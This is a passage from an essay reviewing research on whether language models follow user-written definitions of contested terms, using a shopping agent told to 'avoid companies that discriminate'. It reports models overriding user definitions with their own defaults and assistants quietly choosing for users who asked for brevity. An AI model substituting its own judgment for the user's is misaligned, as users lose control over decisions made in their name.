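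Models can more easily follow a definition that refines a term's usual meaning than one that replaces it, but it is harder to notice when they ignore the refined definition. If the manager's definition changes the label of only eight sellers in 100, a model that ignores it will still label the other 92 correctly.

Tests suggest that models can overlook an exclusion written into a definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) added a note to a category saying that it did not apply to any report that mentioned an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to some reports. A model passed if it dropped the label when both the note and the remark were present and kept it in the other three cases. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did badly. Mistral also labeled a manifesto sentence about funding education "welfare," although the codebook's entry for welfare reads "This category excludes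 education." An office manager who asks a model to avoid companies that discriminate "but ignore settlements" is relying on the same kind of exclusion.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three other models with correct, slightly incorrect and plainly incorrect definitions. It excluded definitions on which experts legitimately disagree, because these would blur the results. Those disputed definitions are the ones that matter most for vague ethical instructions. On a task about whether one sentence logically follows from another, GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions contradicted the labels. On hate speech, it still answered, but less accurately. A user with an unusual definition of discrimination therefore can't count on the model to object.

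### Decisions that resist correction

The closest evidence on refined definitions comes from research on toxic comments. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of online posts, each with its own official definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. It compared the labels the models gave with no definition, with the collection's own definition, and with definitions from other collections.

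Adding the right definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts, the added guidance corrected 34.8% of the errors that models had made when given only the category's name. It corrected 20.8% of the errors in which a model had been more than 90% confident. A sequence of three prompts, which added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, corrected only 18.7% of errors by the end.

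Yet the models did respond to the borrowed definitions. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait, lowered the share of posts labelled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones raised it by 9 to 13 points. A definition can change how readily a model applies a label, and so change the total, without making the model better at telling items apart. These results are therefore consistent with the same models' resistance to correction.

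The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, right or wrong. If an agent applied a definition based on the Corporate Equality Index to an order from the manager who relies on the 1792 Exchange, its confidence would not reveal the mistake. Casanova and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily a fault, because the model may be reporting how sure it is given its instructions.

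The choice of definition mattered more than the choice of model. On comments from a news site, average accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while changing the model changed it by about 5 points on average. One borrowed definition reached 82.6% overall, slightly better than the official ones, possibly because the people who labelled the posts did not quite follow their own official definition. An office manager could likewise write a rule that doesn't match the decisions they would make about actual sellers.

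A simple check is to ask the model what the word means before giving it a definition. Casanova and colleagues did this and measured how closely each model's explanation resembled the official definition. Within a given collection, models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and collection). The office manager could ask two agents what counts as discrimination and choose the one whose answer needs less correcting.

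### Rules the model could not have guessed

Definitions do more when the task depends on rules that a model is unlikely to know. Researchers usually score such tasks with F1, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of deserving items that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect labeller scores 1. With several categories, the reported figure is an average over them.

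*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models code political events from news reports. Under the detailed coding rules, an activist's announcement of a hunger strike is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is labelled "protest", and ending it after negotiations is labelled "yield". Given only the names of the 15 categories, four small open models averaged an F1 score of 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and adding examples, notes on category boundaries and rules for commonly confused cases raised it to 0.633.

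An instruction about discrimination combines both kinds of task. The model already has a strong idea of what discrimination is, as it does of toxicity, and a definition may change that only slightly. But it can't infer from the word alone that it should count settlements, ignore cases older than five years and include a seller's owner. Rules like these are the parts of a written definition most likely to be worth the manager's effort.

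Reversing the order of the codebook's entries also changed 21.2% of the same models' answers, although every name and definition stayed the same. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the different answers. Reordering the clauses in the office manager's policy could likewise change which sellers a model excludes.

He and colleagues also ran a swap test, and F1 fell to between 0.064 and 0.191. But their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models had to handle contradictory guidance as well as familiar labels.

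More guidance does not always help. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label bias in posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Its accuracy was 68% without guidelines, 63% with them and 58% with both guidelines and examples. This evidence is weak because the three samples differed in size and most posts belonged to only two of the seven categories.

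### Stronger models and neutral names

Most of these experiments used small or old models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. The best models, then, almost always apply a short, explicit redefinition correctly.

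Definitions are harder to apply in real documents. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about commercial contracts that define ordinary words in special ways. In one, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, so a distributor need not report misuse of a similar name that isn't listed. Without the definitions, the model got 320 questions wrong. With them, it corrected 163 of those answers but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously got right. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the questions. A model had drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both supported the key on only 13.

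The study also tested whether a model does better when it writes its own definition. On questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 69.9% correctly with no definition, 96.6% with the right one and 70.8% with an explanation it wrote itself. When an agent starts by defining "discriminate" itself, the definition adds no information about what the user means unless the user corrects it, though it may make the agent look careful.

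Asking a model the same question again does not reliably catch errors. When DeepSeek V4 Flash answered one of these questions wrongly, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts about 41% of the time. Familiar words with a special local meaning caused more errors than invented words, presumably because invented words look unfamiliar. "Discriminate" is a familiar word, so giving it a special definition may carry the same risk.

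Developers can train models to rely on definitions. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports that an ordinary instruction-trained model kept only 21% of its score after the labels were swapped. One version trained to follow definitions kept 68%, and another trained directly on swapped labels kept its full score. *CoPE* (2025) describes a content-labelling model whose training included contradictory policies. Similar posts need different labels under different policies, so the model can label them correctly only by reading the policy it is given.

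A user can't retrain the model but can rename the category. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studied small models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In a set of invented support tickets, only the definitions contained the rule for when to escalate. Renaming the options from "escalate" and "hold" to "A" and "B" raised accuracy by 15.1 percentage points. The paper suggests asking the same question twice, with the same definitions but different option names, to see whether the probabilities change.

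However, neutral names remove information that models can use. Halterman and Keith found that models did worse when "LABEL_1" replaced "riot". The familiar word is probably useful if the office manager's definition is close to the usual meaning of discrimination, but "Category A" may be safer if the definition is unusual, as it would be for a manager who cares only about women-only events.

### What worked examples add

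A person who can't put a rule into words may still be able to say which firms it should apply to. Examples like these strongly influence models, sometimes more than the definition does.

Mishra and colleagues tested this by swapping two labels in each collection, such as "assassination" and "terrorism" in the violence reports. For each new text, they added the eight to 20 most similar human-labelled texts to the prompt as examples. These examples either kept their old labels, which contradicted the new definitions, or had new labels that matched the new definitions. The table shows the F1 scores, with the last column giving the results for the original definitions and labels as a comparison.

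| Model and texts | New definitions only | With contradicting examples | With agreeing examples | Nothing exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, violence | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, violence | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
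| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |

Relabelling the examples to agree with the definitions raised Mistral's score on the violence reports from 0.370 to 0.739, close to the 0.774 it scored when nothing had been exchanged. Relabelling did not change the definitions or the texts of the examples, so the labels caused the increase.

Contradicting examples lowered both models' scores on the protest reports but raised Mistral's on the violence reports and the manifestos, probably because the examples were still correct for every category except the two that were swapped. Those two categories covered about 87% of the protest reports, 51% of the violence reports and 18% of the manifesto sentences, so the correct examples could help most on the manifestos and least on the protest reports.

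Written definitions gave some protection against mislabelled examples. With two labels swapped in the examples and no codebook, Llama switched 71% of its manifesto labels within that pair to the wrong one. Adding the original codebook cut this to 9%. On the violence reports, the codebook reduced the share only from 89% to 79%.

Much of the benefit of examples may come from their resemblance to the text being labeled. Mishra and colleagues compared Mistral with a method that uses no language model and gives each text the most common label among the examples most similar to it. On the manifestos and violence reports, this method achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples had brought. A shopping agent that learns from "The airline: exclude" might similarly conclude that it should avoid airlines.

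Some systems decide new cases entirely by comparing them with past ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes content moderation that looks up similar cases in a library, which moderators edit to change the policy instead of retraining a model. An agent could use an office manager's past decisions about sellers in the same way. But if the manager later rewrites the definition and leaves the old decisions in place, those decisions will contradict the new definition, and the agent may continue to apply the old policy.

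### Ruling out readings with labelled firms

A labelled firm can rule out every reading that would have treated it differently. If R is the set of possible readings and E the set of examples, the readings that remain are

R(E) = {r in R : r gives firm f the label y, for every example (f, y) in E}.

In the earlier table of ten invented companies, a single example can be enough to identify which of the four readings is meant. Only the Equality Index reading excludes the brewer, so "exclude the brewer" rules out the other three. "Exclude the software company" leaves only the 1792 Exchange reading, and "exclude the insurer" leaves only the reading based on diversity cases. No single company identifies the reading based on rulings and settlements, because every company that reading excludes is also excluded by another. "Keep the paper maker" rules out nothing, because all four readings keep it.

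If the agent doesn't know which reading the manager intends, the best firms to ask about are the bank and the airline, because each of the four possible pairs of answers leaves a different reading.

| Bank | Airline | Reading left |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Exclude | 1792 Exchange |
| Exclude | Keep | Rulings and settlements |
| Keep | Exclude | Diversity cases |
| Keep | Keep | Equality Index |

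The airline and the carmaker would be a poor pair of examples, although they look balanced. Every reading excludes exactly one of them, so the manager's second answer adds nothing to the first. Suppose the manager who relies on the 1792 Exchange excludes the airline and keeps the carmaker. Both the 1792 reading and the reading based on the diversity cases fit those answers. If the agent settles on the diversity cases, it will match both examples but exclude the insurer, which this manager doesn't object to, and keep the bank and the software company, which the manager wanted to avoid.

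A mistaken example is worse. If the same manager adds "The insurer: exclude" because of an old quarrel over a bill, the example rules out the correct reading and leaves only the diversity cases.

Real firms often have several records, so an example without a reason is ambiguous. Either manager might say "Exclude Walmart", one because it left the Equality Index and the other because of its old High Risk rating. Adding the reason would distinguish the two instructions and give the agent a better basis for generalising than Walmart's being a large retailer.

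Examples can't replace a definition when there are many possible readings. Each label has two values, so n labelled firms can separate at most 2ⁿ readings. Six firms can separate only 64, so singling out one of the 72 readings counted earlier could take seven, even if their records differ in the right ways. It is quicker to write "final rulings only, past five years, including owners" and add two examples for the part that is hard to put into words. The manager then has to check that the examples fit the rule. "Exclude companies that have lost or settled a case, such as the software company" is contradictory because the software company has done neither, and the agent could follow either the rule or the example.

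### A direct test on firms

None of the experiments above had a model exclude firms using a user-supplied definition. The ESG surveys by Li and Yu are closer in subject but did not include questions about particular companies. Researchers could build a direct test from the methods already described without much difficulty.

The researchers would first write files on several hundred invented sellers. Each file would list the same kinds of information, including any complaints, settlements and rulings with their dates, the seller's staff programmes, its ratings and its owner. Using invented names would prevent a real company's reputation from affecting the result. A model would then label every seller under the bare instruction, "avoid companies that discriminate". The researchers would run this several times to find out which sellers the model avoids by default and how many labels change by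 chance.

Next, the model would label the same sellers with a written definition. There could be four of these, matching the four lists in the earlier table. The useful firms are those where the definition and the model's default disagree, because on all the others a model that ignored the definition would still appear to follow it. The score would be

F = (disputed firms labelled as the definition requires) / (all disputed firms).

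A model that applied the definition perfectly would score 1, and one that kept to its default would score 0. Unlike the swap test, this score measures how a model responds to definitions real users might hold.

Varying two more parts of the prompt would separate the effects of the definition, the category's name and the examples. The category could be called "discriminates" or "Category A", and the prompt could include no examples, examples that agree with the definition or examples that contradict it. With four definitions, that makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of the prompt. For 200 sellers, each model would make 4,800 decisions, a modest number by the standards of these studies.

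The most interesting comparison would be between definitions. If a model scored 0.9 with the Equality Index definition and 0.6 with the 1792 definition, the office manager using the first could steer it much more easily than the one using the second, even though both had written down exactly what they meant. A fair test would need matched files, like the paired mentoring schemes described earlier, and enough of them. With 100 disputed firms per definition and scores near 0.8, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take around 500 firms per definition.

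*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compares three ways for users to build their own content filters: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. In a second stage, researchers could have office managers use the same three methods to filter sellers, then ask each manager to judge 30 new sellers by hand. Comparing each manager's choices with the agent's would show which method best conveyed the manager's meaning for the time it took. It would also reveal when a manager's written rule doesn't match their decisions, which no test with a fixed answer key can do.

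## Whose judgment the result expresses

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to order toner and "avoid companies that discriminate", and the agent passes over a wholesaler that settled a claim by a Black job applicant. The exclusion could express the manager's judgment, since the agent was following the manager's instruction, or the model's, since the manager never mentioned settlements and the model treated one as enough to exclude the wholesaler. It could also express both, and one might try to measure how much each contributed.

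### Asking for the concept

People can mean more by a word than the examples they have in mind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books on how judges should read the vague clauses of the US Constitution. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. If a child later convinces him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along.

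In Dworkin's terms, the parent has appealed to the concept of fairness without laying down a particular conception of it. People share a concept if they agree on many standard cases and use those to test harder ones. A conception is a theory of why the standard cases are unfair, and people who share the concept can hold different theories. A parent who listed verdicts on controversial cases, or told the children to settle them by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, would be laying down a conception.

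An office manager who thinks of discrimination as refusing to hire Black applicants may never have considered a height rule for warehouse staff. If the agent excludes a seller with such a rule and explains that it shuts out most women for no good reason, the manager might agree that this is discrimination too. On Dworkin's account, the agent would then have done what the manager asked.

Other users who give the same instruction would react differently. The manager who relies on the 1792 Exchange might hear a good argument for excluding a firm that doesn't insure unmarried partners and reply, "That isn't what I asked for." This manager had a specific idea of discrimination in mind but didn't spell it out, so an agent that reasons its way to a different one has misunderstood the instruction.

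Even when the user appeals to the concept, much of the judgment passes to whoever receives the instruction. The parent in Dworkin's example makes the children responsible for "developing and applying their own conception of fairness". The children can still fail, so they aren't free to do as they like. By the same reasoning, a user who wants the agent to find out what discrimination really is leaves the answer to the model.

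### Filling gaps by purpose

An agent can fill many gaps in an instruction without putting its own view in place of the user's. In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the jurist Francis Lieber describes a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands that he should go soon, and that the money is for the meat and not a present. He should go to the usual butcher, buy the kind of meat the household usually has in its soup, and get the best he can for a fair price. He should then return the change and bring the meat home in good condition for the family, not for himself.

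The housekeeper mentioned none of these eight points. Lieber argues that listing them would not have removed every doubt, because each would have needed further explanation. He recalls nursery tales about a pedant so anxious to speak with perfect clarity that he never manages to ask for food, and starves.

Klass (2015) notes in *Interpretation and Construction 1* that legal scholars commonly trace the distinction between interpretation and construction to Lieber's book. Roughly, interpretation is working out what words mean, and construction is deciding what to do when their meaning doesn't settle the question. For example, working out that "companies" includes a seller on an online marketplace is interpretation, while deciding to ignore cases more than five years old is construction.

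The servant's purchase still carries out the housekeeper's decision, because her purpose and the household's habits determine the details. But the servant knows what goes into the household's soup because he has lived there. A newly installed shopping agent has no comparable information about the manager's views on settlements. It would be closer to the servant's position after 200 orders in which the manager had accepted some sellers and rejected others.

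People also seem more willing to let AI apply moral rules than define them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 US residents about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. About half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them. The rest read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to define them. Participants then used a slider to show whether a human (0) or an AI (100) would lead to more ethical outcomes. On average, both groups favoured the human, but less strongly for applying the rules (46.9) than for defining them (34.5).

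In the team's other four studies, each participant read about either an AI or a human checking whether rules were followed, and people responded better to the AI. Intentions to buy a company's athletic shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 when an AI monitored its factories and 4.53 when an executive did. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI has no ulterior motives. That belief is not fully justified, since several models judge their own developers more leniently than other companies. The participants were also judging other people's use of AI, not instructing an agent themselves. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that most users who write "avoid companies that discriminate" want the model to work out its own theory of discrimination.

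### When the user has no view

Lieber lists many causes of obscurity, one of which is that the speaker may not be clear about the subject. A manager who has never thought about mentoring schemes has no opinion of them for the agent to discover. The agent's verdict on such a scheme therefore can't express the manager's view, though it may still serve the manager's general purpose.

The manager may not realise that the agent has made such a choice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 scenarios in which the user had a choice to make. It classed an answer as directive if two judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's memory held only neutral facts about the user, at most 3% of answers were directive. A stored preference for short answers raised the rate to between 3% and 38%, and an explicit request to keep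 things simple raised it to between 15% and 55%. Users who ask for brevity are not asking the assistant to make their ethical choices. Because the preference is stored in the assistant's memory, they also don't see why the assistant decided for them.

A default in a popular model can affect millions of people. Suppose 60% of users would count settlements as evidence of discrimination, 40% would not, and the model counts them for everyone who doesn't say either way. The 60% get the list they would have wanted, but only by luck. They would have got the same list if they had held the opposite view, so they have no more control over it than the 40% do.

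W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives a reason to doubt that developers can make the question of whose judgment a model expresses unimportant by having it get discrimination right. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or official judges, where the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in fast bowling, another in straight bowling, and others in height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over the undecided. They all mean "those who play best" by "champions", but they have no general principle for deciding whether fast bowling is better than straight bowling.

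Gallie thinks that art, democracy and social justice work in a similar way. He sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can describe its worth differently by ranking those parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
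5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs.
6. All sides claim descent from a common model, which Gallie calls an exemplar.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was good in the exemplar.

The last two are meant to answer the objection that the two sides might mean different things by the same word and would stop arguing if someone pointed this out.

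"Discrimination" is a term of blame, so strictly it fails the first condition, but the ideal behind it, equal treatment, fits fairly well. Both sides of the American dispute over diversity programmes appeal to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which could serve as their exemplar. Gallie's account of social justice resembles that dispute. He describes justice either as giving individuals what they have earned or as sharing what people produce together so that everyone who takes part can live decently. Someone who holds the first view is more likely to object to the mentoring scheme, and someone who holds the second is more likely to see it as a remedy.

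Gallie thinks respectable arguments and evidence sustain disputes over contested words, even though no argument can end them. He doesn't conclude that every use of such a word is equally good. Dworkin assumes that one conception can be superior to another. The two positions are compatible, because a model could arrive at the best conception of discrimination and still be unable to prove it to a manager who holds another. Telling the model to get it right gives it a standard to aim at, but the resulting judgment is still the model's.

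Almost any conception of discrimination condemns a firm that refuses to hire Black applicants, so a model hardly needs its own theory of discrimination to exclude one. The difficulty is with the disputed firms, which made up nine of the ten in the invented example.

Gallie's seventh condition suggests a separate worry about shared defaults. In his example of a championship, undecided spectators choose a side after watching the play and hearing the arguments. If one model applies the same reading of an instruction for millions of users who never see that reading, those users in effect support one side of a dispute they may not know exists.

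### Changing the model and changing the user

If authorship comes in degrees, an experiment could estimate how much of the result to attribute to the model and how much to the user. A researcher could keep the user and the instruction fixed, run the task on a different model, and measure how much the list of excluded firms changes, then repeat the test with the same model and a different user. If changing the model alters the list more than changing the user does, the model has the larger share, and vice versa.

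The overlap between the lists supplies a measure:

movement = 1 − overlap.

Suppose the first office manager adds "especially against gay staff" to the instruction, and the second adds "especially against people with traditional beliefs". Two models then judge the ten invented companies. The lists below are made up for illustration.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | brewer, carmaker, grocer | airline, bank, clothing chain, hotel chain, software company |
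| Model B | brewer, carmaker, grocer, hotel chain | airline, bank, carmaker, hotel chain |

For the first manager, both models exclude three of the four firms that either one excludes, so changing the model changes the list by 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. For the second manager, both exclude three of six, so the change is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50. The average effect of changing the model, M, is therefore 0.375.

Changing the manager moves Model A's list by 1, because its two lists have no firms in common. Model B's lists share two of six firms, a movement of 0.67. The average effect of changing the user, U, is about 0.83. A rough figure for the user's share is

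U / (U + M) = 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.375) ≈ 0.69.

The averages don't show that switching models affects the second manager's list twice as much as the first's. The second manager therefore has less control over the result.

With the bare instruction, both managers type the same words. If the agent knows nothing else about them, each model gives both managers the same list, apart from chance, and U is zero. Suppose Model A excludes the brewer, the carmaker and the grocer, while Model B excludes the bank, the carmaker, the grocer and the hotel chain. They agree on two of the five firms listed, so M is 0.60. The user's share is zero, and the few extra words raised it to more than two-thirds.

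Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, carried out the change-the-model half of this test on real company documents. They gave seven models the question-and-answer sessions from 1,946 earnings calls held by S&P 500 companies in 2024. Every model received the same definitions, scales and instructions for 13 measures, including sentiment, political risk and integrity. The researchers then divided each score into parts:

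score = overall average + call + model + remainder.

The call term reflects differences between documents that show up consistently across the models' scores. The model term reflects each model's tendency to score everything high or low, and the remainder is specific to how one model scores one call. On average, the call accounted for only 34% of the variation in scores, the model for 33% and the remainder for 32%. The call's share was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity, which is probably the closest of these measures to an ethical judgment.

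A more explicit rule did not help. Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count specific items, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide the total by the length of the text. The call's share for this measure was 4%. Bad counting may partly explain this low figure, and it would matter less for a rule such as "exclude firms that lost a case in the past five years".

The researchers used inexpensive models from 2025. Newer, more capable models disagreed less, but they still disagreed. Averaging the seven models' scores ranked companies reliably, by a demanding standard, on ten of the 13 measures, but produced reliable absolute scores on only five. A shopping agent needs absolute scores because it has to decide which scores rule a company out. Asking several models could therefore show the manager which seller looks worst, but not how many to avoid.

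The other half of the test depends heavily on how much the user supplies. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the answers were and the model explained 41%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 4% and 51%. When a prompt describes a person clearly enough, the choice of model can make very little difference. In *Stable Personas* (2026), where models played characters with assigned levels of ADHD traits, the character explained about 90% of the variation and the model less than 3%.

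These shares also depend on which prompts, characters and models the researchers chose. If the characters had all been similar, they would have explained much less of the variation. Likewise, a test with two managers who disagree about everything would make users look more influential than one with managers who disagree only about settlements. In the creative tasks, between 11% and 34% of the variation was between repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model, so researchers who run each combination of prompt and model only once could mistake chance for influence.

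A low M doesn't always mean that the list reflects the user's judgment. If every model has learned the same default from similar training data, switching models will hardly change the list, even though no user chose that default. A high U can also mislead, because an agent might guess a manager's politics from a postcode or a church newsletter in the inbox, and so give people different lists when none of them has expressed an opinion. To measure the users' judgment, the researcher should change only what they say about discrimination. Changing the developer's instructions while keeping the model and the user fixed would separate the developer's influence from the model's.

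### Would the user accept it?

A simpler test is to show the manager how the agent interpreted the instruction and ask whether they accept that interpretation. This suits Dworkin's kind of instruction, because a manager who had never thought about height rules can read the agent's reasoning and adopt it. If the manager says no, that at least shows the judgment was not theirs.

A yes is harder to interpret, because people tend to accept what they are shown. Suppose a researcher shows half of a large group of managers a reading that counts settlements, and 80% accept it. The other half see a reading that ignores settlements, and 75% accept it. If the two halves are alike, at least 80 + 75 − 100 = 55% of managers would accept whichever reading they were shown. Their acceptance doesn't show which reading they would have chosen.

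*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a stricter design. Fifty people compared pairs of texts and justified their preferences in writing. On some trials, the researchers presented the text a participant had rejected as the one they had chosen. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. An endorsement test could include a similar switch by occasionally showing managers the opposite of a rule they had given earlier. If many of them approved it, their approval of the agent's real reading would be weak evidence that the reading matched their judgment.

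Asking people for their reasons may not help much. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict their choices. One proposed explanation is that urgency sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Office managers may have a similar incentive to give respectable reasons for avoiding a seller.

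People can also accept a list without accepting the interpretation behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared AI advisers whose decisions, stated reasons or both matched a participant's values. When participants moved from reading advice to choosing an adviser for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose decisions had matched. Their preferences did not shift reliably between two advisers that made the same matching decision for different reasons. Similarly, a manager might approve a list because it contains the right firms, without noticing that the agent used a rule that would give the wrong answer next month.

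It would be better for the manager to decide before seeing the agent's decisions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to AI more effectively through choices than through written prompts, and that as few as two choices predicted as well as a prompt. Participants often picked the less accurate method when asked which was better. Discrimination involves more disputed questions than many preferences do, so two choices may predict less well here. But if the manager judges ten sellers first and the agent's list matches, the manager can't have been influenced by the agent's answer.

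### Responsibility without authorship

People and organizations can be responsible for a result without having supplied the judgment in it. The government had to answer for ChatGPT's labels in the humanities grants case. Similarly, the office manager can be answerable for an order because they chose the agent and let it pay, even if none of the judgment was theirs by the change-the-model test. The developer may also share responsibility for a default it could have foreseen, even if nobody at the company decided that settlements should count.

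An organization can also supply the judgment behind a result and bear little responsibility for it. If the agent excludes every firm that scores below 90 on the Corporate Equality Index, most of the criteria come from the Human Rights Campaign, which publishes the index. The agent's model and the manager together chose only the index and the cutoff. But the Human Rights Campaign didn't place the order and may never learn that someone used its ratings this way.

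Bartholomew (2026) argues in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that shopping gives people a sense of "personal and ethical authorship", for example when they choose fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics. A manager who delegates ethical choices to an agent loses that sense, even if they accept the blame for what the agent chooses. In a Bain & Company survey that Bartholomew cites, most consumers said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own.

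### Can a developer stay neutral?

A developer might say that it takes no political position because its users set the criteria. On this view, a manager who relies on the Equality Index and one who relies on the 1792 Exchange would get different lists, and the developer would have no opinion about either.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach reflective neutrality, because the system mirrors each user's leanings. The paper contrasts it with uniform neutrality, where the system treats all users alike. In the paper's comparison, reflective neutrality does well on usefulness, clarity and user control, but not on safety or fairness, partly because it can reinforce the views people already hold. Uniform neutrality does well on fairness and badly on user control. An agent given only the bare instruction can't be neutral in both ways,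 because it either guesses each manager's politics or ignores them.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible but that a system can be more or less neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A developer that lets users write their own definitions could reasonably claim that it doesn't aim to help either side. But it can't promise that sellers favoured by the left and the right will lose equal amounts of business, since that depends on who its users are and what they ask for.

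The developer's claim is weakest for users who set no criteria, because letting the model's training fill the gaps in their instructions is also a choice. Even when users write a definition, a model may follow one side's definition more faithfully than the other's, as Model B did in the example above. Some criteria also force the developer to take a position. If a user tells the agent to avoid firms with Muslim owners, the developer must either let it comply or make it refuse, and neither is neutral between that user and the firms.

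Defenders of neutrality have a good answer on defaults. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an answer by whether people on opposing sides approve of it. The method first excludes any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. Among the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. A developer can therefore measure neutrality without deciding who is right.

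In a test of the idea, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph came closest to the standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. The models' ordinary answers did worse. Those from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, but Grok's did not.

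A developer could choose its default reading of "discriminate" in the same way. Suppose a survey of both kinds of manager gave these invented results:

| Default reading | Approval, Equality Index users | Approval, 1792 Exchange users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Equality Index score | 85% | 20% | 65 |
| 1792 High Risk rating | 15% | 85% | 70 |
| Lost or settled a case | 60% | 55% | 5 |

No reading in the table does better than another with both groups, and court records have by far the smallest gap between the groups. The developer could defend using court records as the default to either manager without claiming that they capture what discrimination really is.

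Critics can reply that this moves the political choice elsewhere. Someone has to decide which groups count as the opposing sides, and a disabled user may have concerns that neither side's rating covers. Equal approval is also a contestable goal, since people who think one side is wrong about discrimination won't see why the two should count equally. Stray and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They argue that the public needs some widely trusted neutral systems, but not that every AI should be neutral.

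An agent also has less room to be balanced when it buys something than when it writes. If each seller is acceptable to only one side, the agent can't place a balanced order, but it can still ask a balanced question before it buys.
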